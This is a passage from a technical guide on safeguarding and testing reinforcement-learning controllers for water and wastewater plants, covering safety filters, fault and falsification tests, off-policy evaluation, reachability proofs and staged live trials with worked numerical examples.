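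They tested the method in simulation on a year of demand for 20 buildings. They also added random noise to the demand to create conditions unlike the training data.

| Controller | Average energy cost, US$ | Highest risk ratio, normal demand | Highest risk ratio, noisy demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Network alone | 6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| Agent trained to limit average risk | 6,584 | 4.60 | 7.68 |
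| Combined, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Combined, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 6,690 | 3.40 | 5.68 |

The energy costs are for normal demand. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the combined controller spent 6% less on energy than the fallback and the unprotected network spent 16% less, so the protection removed more than half of the saving. Yang and colleagues define the risk ratio relative to the fallback, but the fallback's ratio is 2.04, not 1. The ratios must therefore use another reference, perhaps the best schedule in hindsight. The combined controller never broke its limit in the tests, but the agent trained to limit average risk often did.

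The strength of this guarantee depends on the fallback, and it limits a total rather than the tank level in any single hour, so a water utility would still need a hard minimum for fire reserves. The method also has to calculate what state the plant would be in now if the fallback had been running from the start. This takes one addition and one subtraction per hour for a tank, but it would take an accurate biological model for activated sludge.

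### When the model is wrong

Barrier functions, shields and predictive filters all rely on predictions. When the 5-metre tank is 0.1 metres from full, the filter allows a rise of 0.02 metres. With an assumed minimum draw of 30 cubic metres, that lets the pump deliver 32. If customers draw only 10 cubic metres on a quiet night, the level rises by 0.22 metres and the tank overflows.

Model errors can be as simple as a wrong unit. The two Aalborg pond studies print the same five rain intensities, but in millimetres a minute in 2021 and centimetres a minute in 2024. Even in centimetres, all the forecast rain falling on the printed catchment of 0.59 hectares would raise the pond by only about 6 cm. The simulated pond rose by 200 cm, so at least one printed value must be wrong. The model the researchers ran may well be correct, but a filter built from the printed values would give a worthless guarantee.

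Sewer control has similar problems. Van der Werf, Kapelan and Langeveld examine the risks of using MPC with an imperfect internal model, real rain forecasts and a sewer system whose capacity changes over time. They note that studies of MPC's potential often neglect these uncertainties.

In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even small deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. Engineers can also compare each prediction with the next measurement. If the gap repeatedly exceeds the error the filter allows for, the filter's guarantee no longer applies and the fallback should take over.

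### Shared sensors and impossible demands

Even with a perfect model, the filter can fail to enforce a limit if it receives a false reading. In the disinfection illustration, suppose the chlorine analyser reads 0.5 mg/L too high. The agent and the filter both receive a reading of 1.6 mg/L, but the real residual is 1.1 and the product is 44 instead of 60. With a second analyser, the filter could use the lower of the two readings until someone finds the fault. Random noise is easier to include in the design than a constant bias, which can't be removed by averaging more readings. *Controlling stormwater detention ponds under partial observability*, by Kim, Goorden and colleagues, computes pond strategies from noisy measurements of the water height.

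Sometimes no safe action exists. When Goorden and colleagues started the 2021 simulation with the water at 150 cm, UPPAAL Stratego found no strategy to prevent overflow. They suggest using this result as a flood warning, so that operators can release as much water as possible or protect the area downstream. In the 2024 study, a controller that chose valve settings at random led to overflow in at least 95% of runs from the same level. This doesn't show that overflow was very likely under any strategy, as they concluded, because a random controller wastes capacity that a valve at its largest setting would use.

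When the software can't find a command that meets every limit, it must still send one to the plant. The engineer should rank the limits in advance, because otherwise arbitrary weights in the optimiser will determine which limit it breaks. At a drinking-water plant, the software could first relax the energy target, then reduce the flow to customers, but never relax the disinfection requirement. If even a reduced flow can't meet that requirement, the trip closes the outlet.

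### Frequent switching

A decision program with one threshold can switch repeatedly between the agent and the fallback. Suppose the fallback takes over at 4.5 metres and lowers the level to 4.49. The agent then returns and raises it again. Each cycle wears the pump and disturbs the flow. Setting a lower threshold for the agent's return, say 4.2 metres, and a minimum time under the fallback prevents this. After a fault in the agent, an operator should approve its return.

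Switching can also be part of the optimised strategy. In the 2021 pond study, the strategy alternated between the small and medium valve settings for a day to produce an average flow between them. Goorden and colleagues suggest adding a fourth setting to save the energy used by this switching. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank, the limit on switching is part of the safety specification, so the shield accounts for it. If engineers instead add a minimum waiting time after computing the shield, the delay may block an action that the shield relies on.

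### Agents that depend on the filter

An agent can learn to rely on corrections. Suppose it proposes zero chlorine at every step and the filter always raises the dose to the minimum. If training credits the agent's proposal with the resulting reward, the agent has no reason to stop proposing zero. Alshiekh and colleagues describe this form of training and an alternative that penalizes the rejected proposal. With either method, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the filter has to stay on after training.

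Training without the shield avoids this dependence but can perform badly once the shield is added. Brorholt and colleagues compared both approaches on a simulated car that must follow another car closely without hitting it. The agent trained with the shield had a penalty of 6,912, which was 39% lower than the 11,371 for an agent given the shield only after training. The shield kept overriding actions the second agent had learned, and always choosing the lowest-penalty safe replacement reduced its penalty by only 5%. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train inside a filter and still reach the best performance that the safety limits allow. This result applies to performance after unlimited training and does not cover how the agent would behave without the filter.

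A utility should therefore train the agent with the filter and treat the two as one controller. If a technician bypasses the filter for maintenance, the fallback must take over at the same moment. The plant should also log both the action the agent proposed and the action the filter applied. A log of applied actions alone would show a steady, safe dose even if the agent had proposed zero chlorine every 15 minutes for a month.

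## Testing the controller before it acts on the plant

Before a trained agent moves a real pump, an engineer can test it in simulation, against old plant records and by mathematical proof. The tests should cover the complete controller, including the safety filter and the fallback, with the policy frozen. The order matters because several later tests run on the simulator, so its errors affect their results.

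| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator validation | How closely the model follows the plant, including after a setpoint change | Its accuracy in conditions missing from the records |
| Stress and fault tests | How the controller copes with the storms and failures that the engineer thought of | How it copes with any others |
| Falsification | A specific disturbance that causes a breach | That no such disturbance exists |
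| Off-policy evaluation | An estimate of performance from real plant data | The effect of actions that operators never took |
| Formal verification | That nothing in a stated range leads to a breach | That the real plant stays in that range and behaves like the model |
| Uneventful running | An upper limit on the breach rate | That severe breaches are rare enough, within a practical time |

### Predicting periods the simulator has not seen

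The engineer fits the simulator to records from one period and tests it on records from a later one. Each test run should last as long as the agent's decisions take to have their effect, because the simulator's errors build up over the run.

Simethy and colleagues tested their simulator of the Avedøre plant on 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps (about 33 hours) each. The typical error in ammonium was 0.82 mg/L, at a plant where ammonium normally ranges from 0.1 to 12 mg/L. That is accurate enough to distinguish two very different aeration plans, but not to tell whether ammonium will peak at 3.7 or 4.3 mg/L when the limit is 4.

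A simulator should at least predict more accurately than a forecast that nothing will change. In a smaller sample of 64 runs, the simulator was more accurate than this forecast over the full 33 hours for ammonium, nitrate and oxygen, but not for nitrous oxide or suspended solids. An engineer could therefore use it to test an ammonium limit but not a solids limit.

The choice of test periods can make a simulator look better than it is. Simethy and colleagues could use only 4.4% of the possible periods at Avedøre, because they needed 1,000 steps with no missing readings. Readings there go missing more often in some phases of the process than in others, so the test periods may not represent ordinary operation.

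Averages can also leave out the worst runs. In *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) compared the same simulator with a newer one on records from Agtrup, a second Danish plant, training each four times. One of the four trained copies of the older simulator broke down completely in 5 of its 10 test runs, and according to a footnote, the published averages omit those runs. An engineer should count a breakdown as a failed test, since an agent will train on whatever the simulator produces.

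### Predicting the effect of a change

A simulator can forecast normal operation well and still mispredict the effect of a setpoint change. Using a simulator of the Avedøre plant, Simethy and colleagues raised the planned oxygen setpoint by 0.2 mg/L in two test periods. After ten hours, simulated ammonium was higher by 1.38 mg/L in one period and 0.53 mg/L in the other. Lowering the setpoint by the same amount reduced ammonium by 1.07 and 1.73 mg/L. If nitrification were the only process involved, raising the oxygen setpoint would reduce ammonium and lowering it would increase ammonium.

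Simethy and colleagues don't read these responses as cause and effect, and the plant's own controls may explain them. Those controls respond to ammonium, so if they raise the oxygen setpoint when ammonium is high, the two will rise together in the records. A model could then learn that more air raises ammonium, and an agent trained on that model could learn to cut the air to lower ammonium.

The only direct way to check how the simulator responds to a setpoint change is to change the setpoint at the plant. Operators might raise it slightly for four hours on ten randomly chosen days, lower it on ten others, and keep all twenty days out of the training data. The engineer then compares the direction, delay and size of the difference between the two groups with the simulator's prediction.

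Where nobody can run that experiment, a mechanistic model can serve as a reference. The *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* study tested 27 low-oxygen plans on BSM2, the larger benchmark plant. Nitrous oxide exceeded the chosen limit in 17 of them, but the learned simulator rated 15 of those 17 as safe. The safe plans saved a median of 2.4% of aeration energy, while the figure for the unsafe ones reached 7%. An agent looking for energy savings in the learned simulator would therefore tend to choose unsafe plans that the simulator rates as safe.

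When Simethy and colleagues replayed records from Avedøre, a filter that judged plans only by their similarity to past operation still accepted unsafe plans at a rate of 26.6%. Adding a consistency check cut the rate to 4.7%. The check simulates a plan in one run, then again in segments that begin wherever the aeration or inflow changes sharply. A correct model should give nearly the same answer both ways. In one BSM2 example with a nitrous-oxide limit of 0.0465, the single run peaked at 0.0426 and looked safe, but the segmented run peaked at 0.0549 and BSM2 itself gave 0.0599.

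For 16-step plans, the check caught 93 of the 187 that were wrongly approved and blocked only 16 of 653 safe ones. For 24-step plans, it caught none of the 194 that were wrongly approved. Failing the check is therefore a reason to reject a simulation, but passing it isn't enough to certify one.

Developers should also test the agent on a simulator it wasn't trained on. Filipe and colleagues trained their pumping agent on two linked models, one that predicts outflow from pump power and one that predicts tank level from outflow. If the first model overestimated outflow, the agent would pump too little, and a test on the same two models wouldn't reveal the error. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe building several versions of a simulator to represent different ways conditions may have changed since the data were collected. For a treatment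 plant, the versions could differ in growth rates, sensor delay and pump capacity.

### Storms, cold water and broken equipment

BSM1's rain and storm files are a reasonable starting point for stress tests, unless the agent trained on them. The engineer also has to add the faults that the benchmark leaves out.

| Condition | What the engineer changes | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Raises flow and load beyond anything in training | The peak, and the recovery after the rain stops |
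| Cold water | Lowers the microbes' growth rates for several weeks | A slow loss of nitrifiers |
| Frozen sensor | Holds one reading constant just before a load peak | How long the data check takes to notice |
| Biased sensor | Adds an offset and increases it run by run | The smallest offset that causes a breach |
| Lost communications | Blocks the agent's messages, then restores them | The handover in both directions |
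| Stuck valve | Ignores the agent's commands for some hours | Whether the agent keeps asking for more, and what happens when the valve frees |

The cold-water test needs the longest runs. Suppose, for illustration, that winter cuts the nitrifiers' maximum growth rate from 0.5 to 0.3 per day, and that 0.05 of them die each day. With a nine-day sludge age, another 0.11 a day leave with the waste sludge, so they have to grow by about 0.16 a day to survive. They grow only in the aerated tanks, which are two thirds of BSM1's tank volume. At an oxygen level of 1 mg/L, BSM1's formula gives them 71% of their maximum rate, even with plenty of ammonium. Their average growth is then

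$$0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.71 \approx 0.14 \text{ per day}$$

which is too little. At 2 mg/L it is 0.167, just enough. At the summer growth rate, 1 mg/L would have been perfectly safe. The winter shortfall is so small that the population takes over five weeks to halve. A standard 14-day test would show a loss of less than a quarter, and the agent might well pass.

Missing readings are easier to handle than wrong ones. Simethy and colleagues removed the last 360 readings of four sensors before the start of a simulation, and the errors rose by less than 10%. But their model's input indicated that the readings were missing. A frozen analyser keeps reporting the same value with no sign that it is wrong, so this test doesn't show how the model or a controller would react to one.

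For a biased sensor, the engineer should compare the smallest offset that would cause a breach with the smallest that would raise an alarm. Suppose a breach occurs once the chlorine analyser reads 0.2 mg/L too high, but the comparison with a second analyser raises an alarm only at 0.3 mg/L. Offsets between 0.2 and 0.3 mg/L would then cause a breach without raising an alarm, so the engineer should tighten the alarm limit or raise the agent's chlorine target.

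Testing faults in combination matters because a controller may cope with each one alone but fail when they occur together. Again using invented numbers, suppose the agent holds the chlorine reading at 0.9 mg/L and the true residual must stay above 0.5. An analyser that reads 0.2 too high leaves a true residual of 0.7. A storm that uses up 0.3 before the agent can respond leaves 0.6. Together they leave 0.4, which breaches the limit, but the analyser reads 0.6, so the breach doesn't show.

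Nobody can test every combination of faults. Ten faults, each with five possible start times, require 150 tests across three kinds of weather. Testing the faults in pairs requires 3,375 tests, and testing them in groups of three requires 45,000.

### Searching for the worst disturbance

Search-based falsification replaces the fixed list with an optimiser that tries to make the controller fail. Each simulated run gets a score, the margin, which is the closest the plant came to its limit. For a minimum chlorine residual, the margin is

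$$\rho(w) = \min_t\left[C_t(w) - C_{min}\right]$$

where $w$ is the disturbance and $C_t$ is the true residual at time $t$. A negative margin is a breach. The search looks for the disturbance in a permitted set $W$ with the lowest margin:

$$\min_{w \in W}\ \rho(w)$$

In practice, it works like this:

1. The engineer describes a disturbance with a few numbers, such as the storm's start time and size, the analyser's offset and the length of a communications failure, and gives each a plausible range.
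2. The program simulates a few dozen random disturbances and records their margins.
3. It generates new disturbances close to the ones with the lowest margins, and occasionally tries something quite different in case it has settled on the wrong region.
4. It stops when it finds a breach or has used up its allotted runs.

Suppose storms at midnight, 6 a.m. and noon leave margins of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.25 mg/L. The search tries 7 a.m. and gets 0.06. It then adds an analyser offset of 0.1, and the margin falls to −0.02, which is a failure. If the tests had recorded only pass or fail, the first four results would have been identical and would not have shown which storm time was closest to failure.

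The disturbance ranges need to be set carefully, because a program that may choose any storm will pick one that would overwhelm every controller. The engineer can run the fallback through the same disturbance, and if the fallback avoids the breach, the agent is at fault. The search can also exploit a flaw in the simulator, just as evolved chlorine controllers could exploit errors in an imitation of EPANET. The engineer should therefore repeat each breach on a more detailed model before redesigning anything.

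Long simulations slow the search for disturbances that cause a breach. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) proposes synthesized proxy programs for this kind of search. Whichever method finds a breach, the engineer should keep that disturbance as a permanent test and search again after every retraining, since an agent that has learned to handle a storm at 7 a.m. may still fail when one arrives at 8. A search that finds no breach is weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed a disturbance that would cause one.

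### Estimating performance from the plant's log

Every test so far depends on a simulator. Off-policy evaluation tries to avoid one by using what happened at the plant under its old controller. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the recorded periods in which the operators happened to act as the agent would have:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\omega_1 G_1 + \omega_2 G_2 + \dots + \omega_N G_N}{N}, \qquad \omega_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_{i,t}}{q_{i,t}}$$

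$N$ is the number of recorded periods, $G_i$ is the return from period $i$, and $\omega_i$ is that period's weight. For the action recorded at step $t$, $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that the agent would have taken it in the same situation, and $q_{i,t}$ is the probability that the old controller would. The product runs over all $T$ decisions in the period.

Suppose the operators lower a dose 20% of the time and hold it 80% of the time, while the agent would do each half the time. A recorded decrease gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a recorded hold gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A period with one of each gets the product of the two weights, about 1.56.

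The products of these ratios become extreme over many decisions. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of about 9,100. The weights average 1 over many periods, so if a few are that large, most are close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on a handful of records. At one decision every 15 minutes, 50 steps cover about half a day, and a full day at the same ratio would give a weight of about 40 million.

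Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an error bound in which the data needed grows in proportion to the largest possible ratio raised to the power of the number of steps. If 100 half-days were enough to measure the operators' own performance, this worst-case bound would require 910,000 half-days, or about 1,300 years, to evaluate the agent. A largest ratio of 1.02 would require less than three times the original data, but an agent with ratios that close to 1 does almost exactly what the operators do, so it can improve little on their performance.

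A common refinement divides by the sum of the weights instead of $N$. This usually reduces the variance, but *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the amount of data required can still double with every extra step.

A more basic problem is that plant logs seldom contain the probabilities needed for the denominator of the weight. Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers are deterministic. A PI loop, for example, always gives the same output for the same error. Whenever the agent would have done something else, the weight is zero and the engineer learns nothing from the record. Human operators do vary, but nobody writes down that there was a 20% chance of lowering the dose. An engineer can estimate that chance from the log, but the estimate will be wrong if the operators reacted to something that no sensor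 recorded. Gazi and colleagues note that most results in this field assume the probabilities are known. Bloor and colleagues add that old records are a poor guide to the present plant when equipment has worn or been altered.

Model-based estimates don't need the probabilities. One version, fitted Q evaluation, starts with a rough value function and repeatedly refits it to the log, so that

$$Q_{k}(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\,Q_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))$$

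for each recorded step. It has no products that explode, and the log needs to contain only the individual situations and actions that the agent would encounter, not whole days in the right sequence. In exchange, it assumes that the observations describe everything relevant about the plant and that the fitted function is flexible enough. Importance sampling doesn't need a complete description of the plant, as Jiang and Xie explain, and at a treatment plant that is a real advantage. Doubly robust estimators combine the two methods and, with enough data, give the right answer if either part is correct. With a deterministic controller and hidden variables, neither part may be.

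The method is much more promising for a decision that operators make once a day and whose effects are over by evening. Each day is then a separate one-step problem, so there are no ratios to multiply across steps. Suppose a utility chooses its coagulant dose at random each day, with a 25% chance of a low dose, 50% of a normal dose and 25% of a high dose, all within its safe range, and records those probabilities. An agent that would always choose the low dose has a ratio of 4 on low-dose days and zero on the rest. A year would provide about 90 low-dose days, enough for a fair estimate of chemical cost and turbidity, but not of slow membrane fouling.

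### From bounded outputs to a bounded plant

Formal verification can bound a network's outputs over a whole range of inputs, as with the one-neuron chlorine policy. Verifying the effect on the water also requires following the control loop, in which the network's action changes the plant and the plant's new state becomes the network's next input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes this problem for plants modelled with differential equations and mentions an annual competition with a category for it.

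Reachability analysis starts with the set $R_0$ of possible initial states and repeatedly calculates a set that contains every possible next state:

$$R_{k+1} \supseteq \{\,f(x,\pi(x),w)\ :\ x \in R_k,\ w \in W\,\}$$

Here $f$ is the process model and $W$ is the set of permitted disturbances. If no $R_k$ overlaps the forbidden states, the plant is safe for every step the calculation covers.

In an invented example, a tank with a floor area of 100 square metres overflows at 5 metres. Its level $x$ starts between 3.0 and 3.4 metres. Every 15 minutes, a one-neuron policy pumps in $u = \max(0,\ 200 - 50x)$ cubic metres and customers draw between 30 and 50. Simple interval arithmetic gives a pumped volume of 30 to 50 cubic metres, so the next level is between 2.8 and 3.6 metres. After four steps the range has grown to between 1.55 and 5.03 metres, so the calculation can't rule out an overflow.

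The tank is in no danger, however. The calculation has combined the highest level with the hardest pumping, although the policy pumps hardest when the level is low. A better method keeps track of that link. It writes the level as $3.2 + 0.2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The pumped volume is then $40 - 10\varepsilon$ and the demand is $40 + 10\delta$, where $\delta$ is another unknown between −1 and 1. The next level is

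$$3.2 + 0.2\varepsilon + \frac{(40 - 10\varepsilon) - (40 + 10\delta)}{100} = 3.2 + 0.1\varepsilon - 0.1\delta$$

which always lies between 3.0 and 3.4 metres. The level ends in the range where it started, so the proof holds for any number of steps.

Sets in this form are called zonotopes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes CORA, a tool from Koller, Ladner and Althoff at the Technical University of Munich that uses zonotopes to enclose a network's outputs. When the enclosure is too loose, CORA splits the inputs into smaller sets and tries again. It can also analyse closed loops, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance over a fixed time.

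Describing one car following another takes only a few variables, such as the gap and the two speeds. BSM1 has 145, and an agent that remembers past readings adds more. The number of variables matters especially for methods that divide the possible states into a grid. With 20 points per variable, three variables need 8,000 points, while 145 would need more than 10^188. Even for one oil vessel and its pump, the most detailed shield from Brorholt and colleagues needed 1.1 million cells.

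Uncertain measurements make this harder, because the policy acts on sensor readings rather than the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses this problem. In the tank example, a level sensor with an error of 0.1 metres either way would change the pumped volume by up to 5 cubic metres. The level could then drift outside the original range, so the engineer would have to prove safety for a wider one.

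A closed-loop proof is therefore realistic for a storage tank, and perhaps for a simplified chlorine contact tank. For activated sludge, engineers can probably prove only properties of the policy itself, such as that it never lowers the oxygen setpoint while the ammonium reading is above 3 mg/L.

### What a quiet test period proves

After all these tests, a utility may want to rely on a long run without incident. If the chance of a breach is $p$ each day and the days are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ days is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

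$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ninety days without a breach give an upper bound of 3.3% on the daily chance of a breach, which allows about 12 breaches a year. To show that breaches occur less than once in ten years (3,650 days), the utility would need $3 \times 3{,}650 = 10{,}950$ days without a breach, or 30 years. A single breach during that time would raise the requirement to about 47 years.

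A small test set cannot rule out a high failure rate, even when it shows no failures. The best decision rules in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* chose no unsafe plans in three groups of BSM2 scenarios, but Simethy and colleagues state that the true unsafe rate could still be as high as 71%. (That figure is the upper end of a two-sided interval, since the 3/n shortcut fails for such small numbers.) In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) tested a learned dam controller on 13 simulated years and found that it avoided overflows much better than four simple rules. Even if there had been no overflows in those 13 years, the true rate could still be as high as about one every four years.

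Real days aren't independent either. Ninety days of a dry summer provide very little evidence about storms. If the utility retrains the agent or replaces a membrane, the data from earlier days comes from a different system.

Counting only the dangerous days doesn't shorten the test. If the plant has five severe storms a year, one breach in ten years means failing in one storm out of 50. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than this takes 150 storms without a breach, which at five a year still takes 30 years. A simulator can produce 150 storms in an afternoon, but the bound then applies to the simulated plant. It applies to the real plant only to the extent that the simulator responds to storms correctly, which is hard to check because records of severe storms are scarce.

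The missing evidence has to come mainly from protection that people can test on purpose. Suppose an independent trip is designed to stop the harm whenever the agent causes a dangerous condition. If the agent causes one at most once a year and the trip fails at most one time in ten, harm occurs at most once in ten years. Supporting the claim about the agent takes three years in which it never triggers the trip. Supporting the claim about the trip takes about 30 successful tests, which technicians can spread over the same three years so that the tests also catch slow drift. This reasoning holds only if the agent's failures and the trip's failures have no common cause, and only for harm that the trip's sensor can detect in time.

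The utility still needs some assurance during the first three years. It can restrict the agent to a narrow band of setpoints. Operators can then hold the worst setpoint in that band, under supervision, through a busy morning, a cold week and a wet week. If the water stays within its limits each time, the utility has direct evidence about the agent's worst steady choice in those conditions. The utility needs to test rapid switching between the two ends of the band separately.

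## Running live trials and judging reported savings

Engineers run live trials to find out whether a controller is safe enough to be given more authority and whether it saves anything. They can assess safety by widening the controller's authority in stages and watching for problems. Savings are harder to establish because no one can measure what the plant would have used on the same days without the controller.

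### Four stages of authority

The table gives a plan for an agent that sets a coagulant dose once an hour. All the numbers are illustrations.

| Stage | Entry criteria | Stop rule | Evidence gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The frozen controller has passed its simulation and fault tests | More than 1% of proposals fall outside the permitted range | Whether the data link works, and where the agent and the operators disagree |
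| Advice to operators | 30 days in shadow mode with a valid proposal in 99% of hours, and an explanation for every large disagreement | Operators reject more than a quarter of the advice in a week | The effect of the doses that operators accept |
| Closed loop, within 10% of the operators' dose | Successful tests of the trip, the handover and the worst permitted dose | Filtered turbidity above 0.1 NTU for 15 minutes, or two unexplained handovers in a week | A fair comparison of cost and water quality |
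| Closed loop, wider bounds | A completed comparison, including at least one storm | The same, with a return to the previous bounds | Whether the extra room produces extra savings |

Shadow mode exposes faults that may not be visible in old records, such as a flow reading in the wrong units or a value that arrives ten minutes late. It needs care when the agent's actions are changes to the current dose. Suppose the agent proposes cutting the dose by 0.5 mL/min every hour while operators hold it at 6 mL/min. If the software adds up these proposals, its calculated dose reaches zero after 12 hours, but the sensors are still measuring water that received 6 mL/min. The software should therefore apply each proposed change to the actual dose and enter the operators' actions in the agent's record of past actions.

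The advice stage produces the first evidence from real doses, but operators mostly accept advice they already agree with. If they reject every low dose in dirty water, good results from the accepted doses don't show whether the rejected ones would have worked. A very high acceptance rate is also ambiguous, because operators may have stopped checking. Asking operators to write down their own dose before they see the agent's makes them think first, and the record of what they would have done helps later in estimating savings.

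During the closed-loop stage, some events should trigger an immediate switch to the fallback, and others should suspend the stage until engineers find the cause. The team should agree on both lists before the stage starts, because after two months of good savings people are tempted to explain away a bad hour.

Widening the bounds allows setpoints that nobody has tried, so the team should change one limit at a time and repeat the worst-setpoint test after each change. If the team widened the bounds during a dry summer, it should return to narrow ones for the agent's first spring melt.

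### A chemical plant that went through the stages

The best-known industrial example comes from a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* follows the project from 2022 to 2026. Operators at one distillation column were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep a liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS chose this column because conventional control had not fully solved the problem, and kept PID control on the loops where it worked well.

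ENEOS and Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the method, built a simulator from plant data and trained the agent on it. Engineers then reviewed the agent's actions and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its behaviour or the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, operators read the agent's recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted. At one decision every 15 minutes, the agent could have made about 17,500 recommendations in that time, but the trial covered only half a year of weather. Finally, the agent controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the agent off.

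The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. Over the following year, the agent handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) names the algorithm as FKDPP and reports that the agent resumed after a routine shutdown without retraining. The ENEOS manager who presented the case at Yokogawa's user conference said that by 2026 the agent had been in service for more than four years without model-related problems.

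Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage, so these figures are not independent. The 35-day run alone is compatible with a failure chance of up to 8% a day, assuming the days are independent. Four years of service is much stronger evidence of durability, although "no model-related problems" is a looser standard than a published list of alarms and takeovers. The staging transfers best to water treatment, but a utility whose PID loops already work shouldn't expect a similar saving, because the 40% is relative to people moving valves by hand.

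### Finding something to compare with

Many treatment plants split their flow between parallel trains of tanks or filters. If the agent runs one train and the usual controller runs the other, both receive the same water on the same day, so a storm or a cold week affects both. The trains may still differ, for example because one has newer membranes. Swapping the controllers halfway through removes a constant difference. Suppose train A uses 7% less chemical than train B while the agent runs A, and 1% more while the agent runs B. The saving is

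$$\frac{7 + 1}{2} = 4\%$$

and the other 3% of the original gap came from the train. The design fails if the trains affect each other, for example by sharing return sludge. Swapping also doesn't suit slow damage, because a membrane that one controller has fouled stays fouled when the other takes over.

A plant with one treatment train can alternate between controllers, but each period must outlast the effects of the previous controller. At the Drayton Valley pilot, a coagulant change took about three hours to have its full effect on organic carbon, so a trial there could switch daily and discard the data from the first few hours after each switch. Activated sludge with a sludge age of nine days would need periods of several weeks, so only a handful would fit in a year. The order of the controllers in each pair of periods should be random, so that nobody can choose easier days for the agent.

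Cooling systems suit alternation because they respond quickly. *A TELUS AI agent approached sustainability like a chess game* (Woods, 2021) describes the Canadian telecoms company's first live test, in a small data centre with one server and one cooling unit, where a parallel comparison was impossible. The agent had almost complete freedom as long as the room stayed within its thermal guidelines. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google (2022), reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two commercial sites. The later campus chiller study found a similar gain in average efficiency, but with more frequent breaches of the minimum load. Cooling is still an easier case than water treatment, because warm air in a room is a clear warning sign and causes harm slowly.

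The weakest design compares doses before and after the agent took over. Suppose operators averaged 6 mL/min of coagulant in a wet year, and the agent averaged 5.4 in a dry year when operators would have needed 5.5. The agent saved less than 2%, but the before-and-after comparison shows 10%. Engineers can reduce this error by modelling how the operators' past doses varied with turbidity, organic matter and temperature, then predicting what they would have used in the new conditions. The prediction is unreliable if the old records don't cover the new river conditions, or if someone replaced a pump between the two periods.

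### How many days a 5% saving takes

Daily chemical or energy use varies for many reasons, and a short trial can mistake that variation for a saving. For two separate groups of independent days, the number needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of daily use and $\delta$ is the saving to detect. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real saving of this size four times out of five.

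Suppose daily use varies by 20% and the saving is 5%. Then $n$ is about 251 days with each controller, or 502 in all. Detecting a saving half as large takes four times as many days.

Parallel trains need far fewer days, because the weather largely cancels out of the daily difference between them. If that difference varies by 8%, then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 8^2}{5^2} \approx 20.1$$

or 21 days. The condition is demanding. If each train varies by 20% on its own, a difference that varies by only 8% requires a correlation of 0.92 between them. The 21 days also assume that the trains are otherwise identical. Swapping the controllers halfway removes that assumption without adding days to the calculation, apart from those the plant needs to settle. Measuring the original gap under the old controller instead would take about 40 days before the trial and 40 during it.

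Consecutive days resemble each other, so they contain less information than independent ones. If each day's result has a correlation $\rho$ of 0.6 with the day before, and the correlation fades steadily after that, the required number rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho} = \frac{1.6}{0.4} = 4$$

Two long blocks of days would then need about 1,000 days each, and the paired trains about 80 days. For the trains, the relevant correlation is that of the daily differences. Switching controllers every day avoids this increase, because each agent day is next to a similar day. With strict alternation, the same correlation would reduce the total from 502 days to about 126. This works only if the similarity comes from the weather. If today's water still depends on yesterday's controller, the comparison underestimates the difference.

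Good measurements of the incoming water also shorten a trial. If turbidity, temperature and flow explain three quarters of the daily variation in chemical use, adjusting for them cuts the 251 days to about 63.

### Which days and outcomes to count

Operators will take over on difficult days, and they should. But if the analysis leaves those days out, the agent gets credit for having easier water to treat. Suppose clean water needs a dose of 5 mL/min on 80 days and dirty water needs 10 mL/min on the other 20, so the average is 6 mL/min under any controller. If operators take over on all the dirty days and the report counts only the hours under the agent, the agent's average is 5 mL/min, and it appears to save 17% when it has saved nothing. The analysis should count every day assigned to the agent as an agent day, even if operators took over.

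The team should also set in advance the date on which it will judge the saving. Testing for a saving at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. A safety stop rule can still end the trial at any time.

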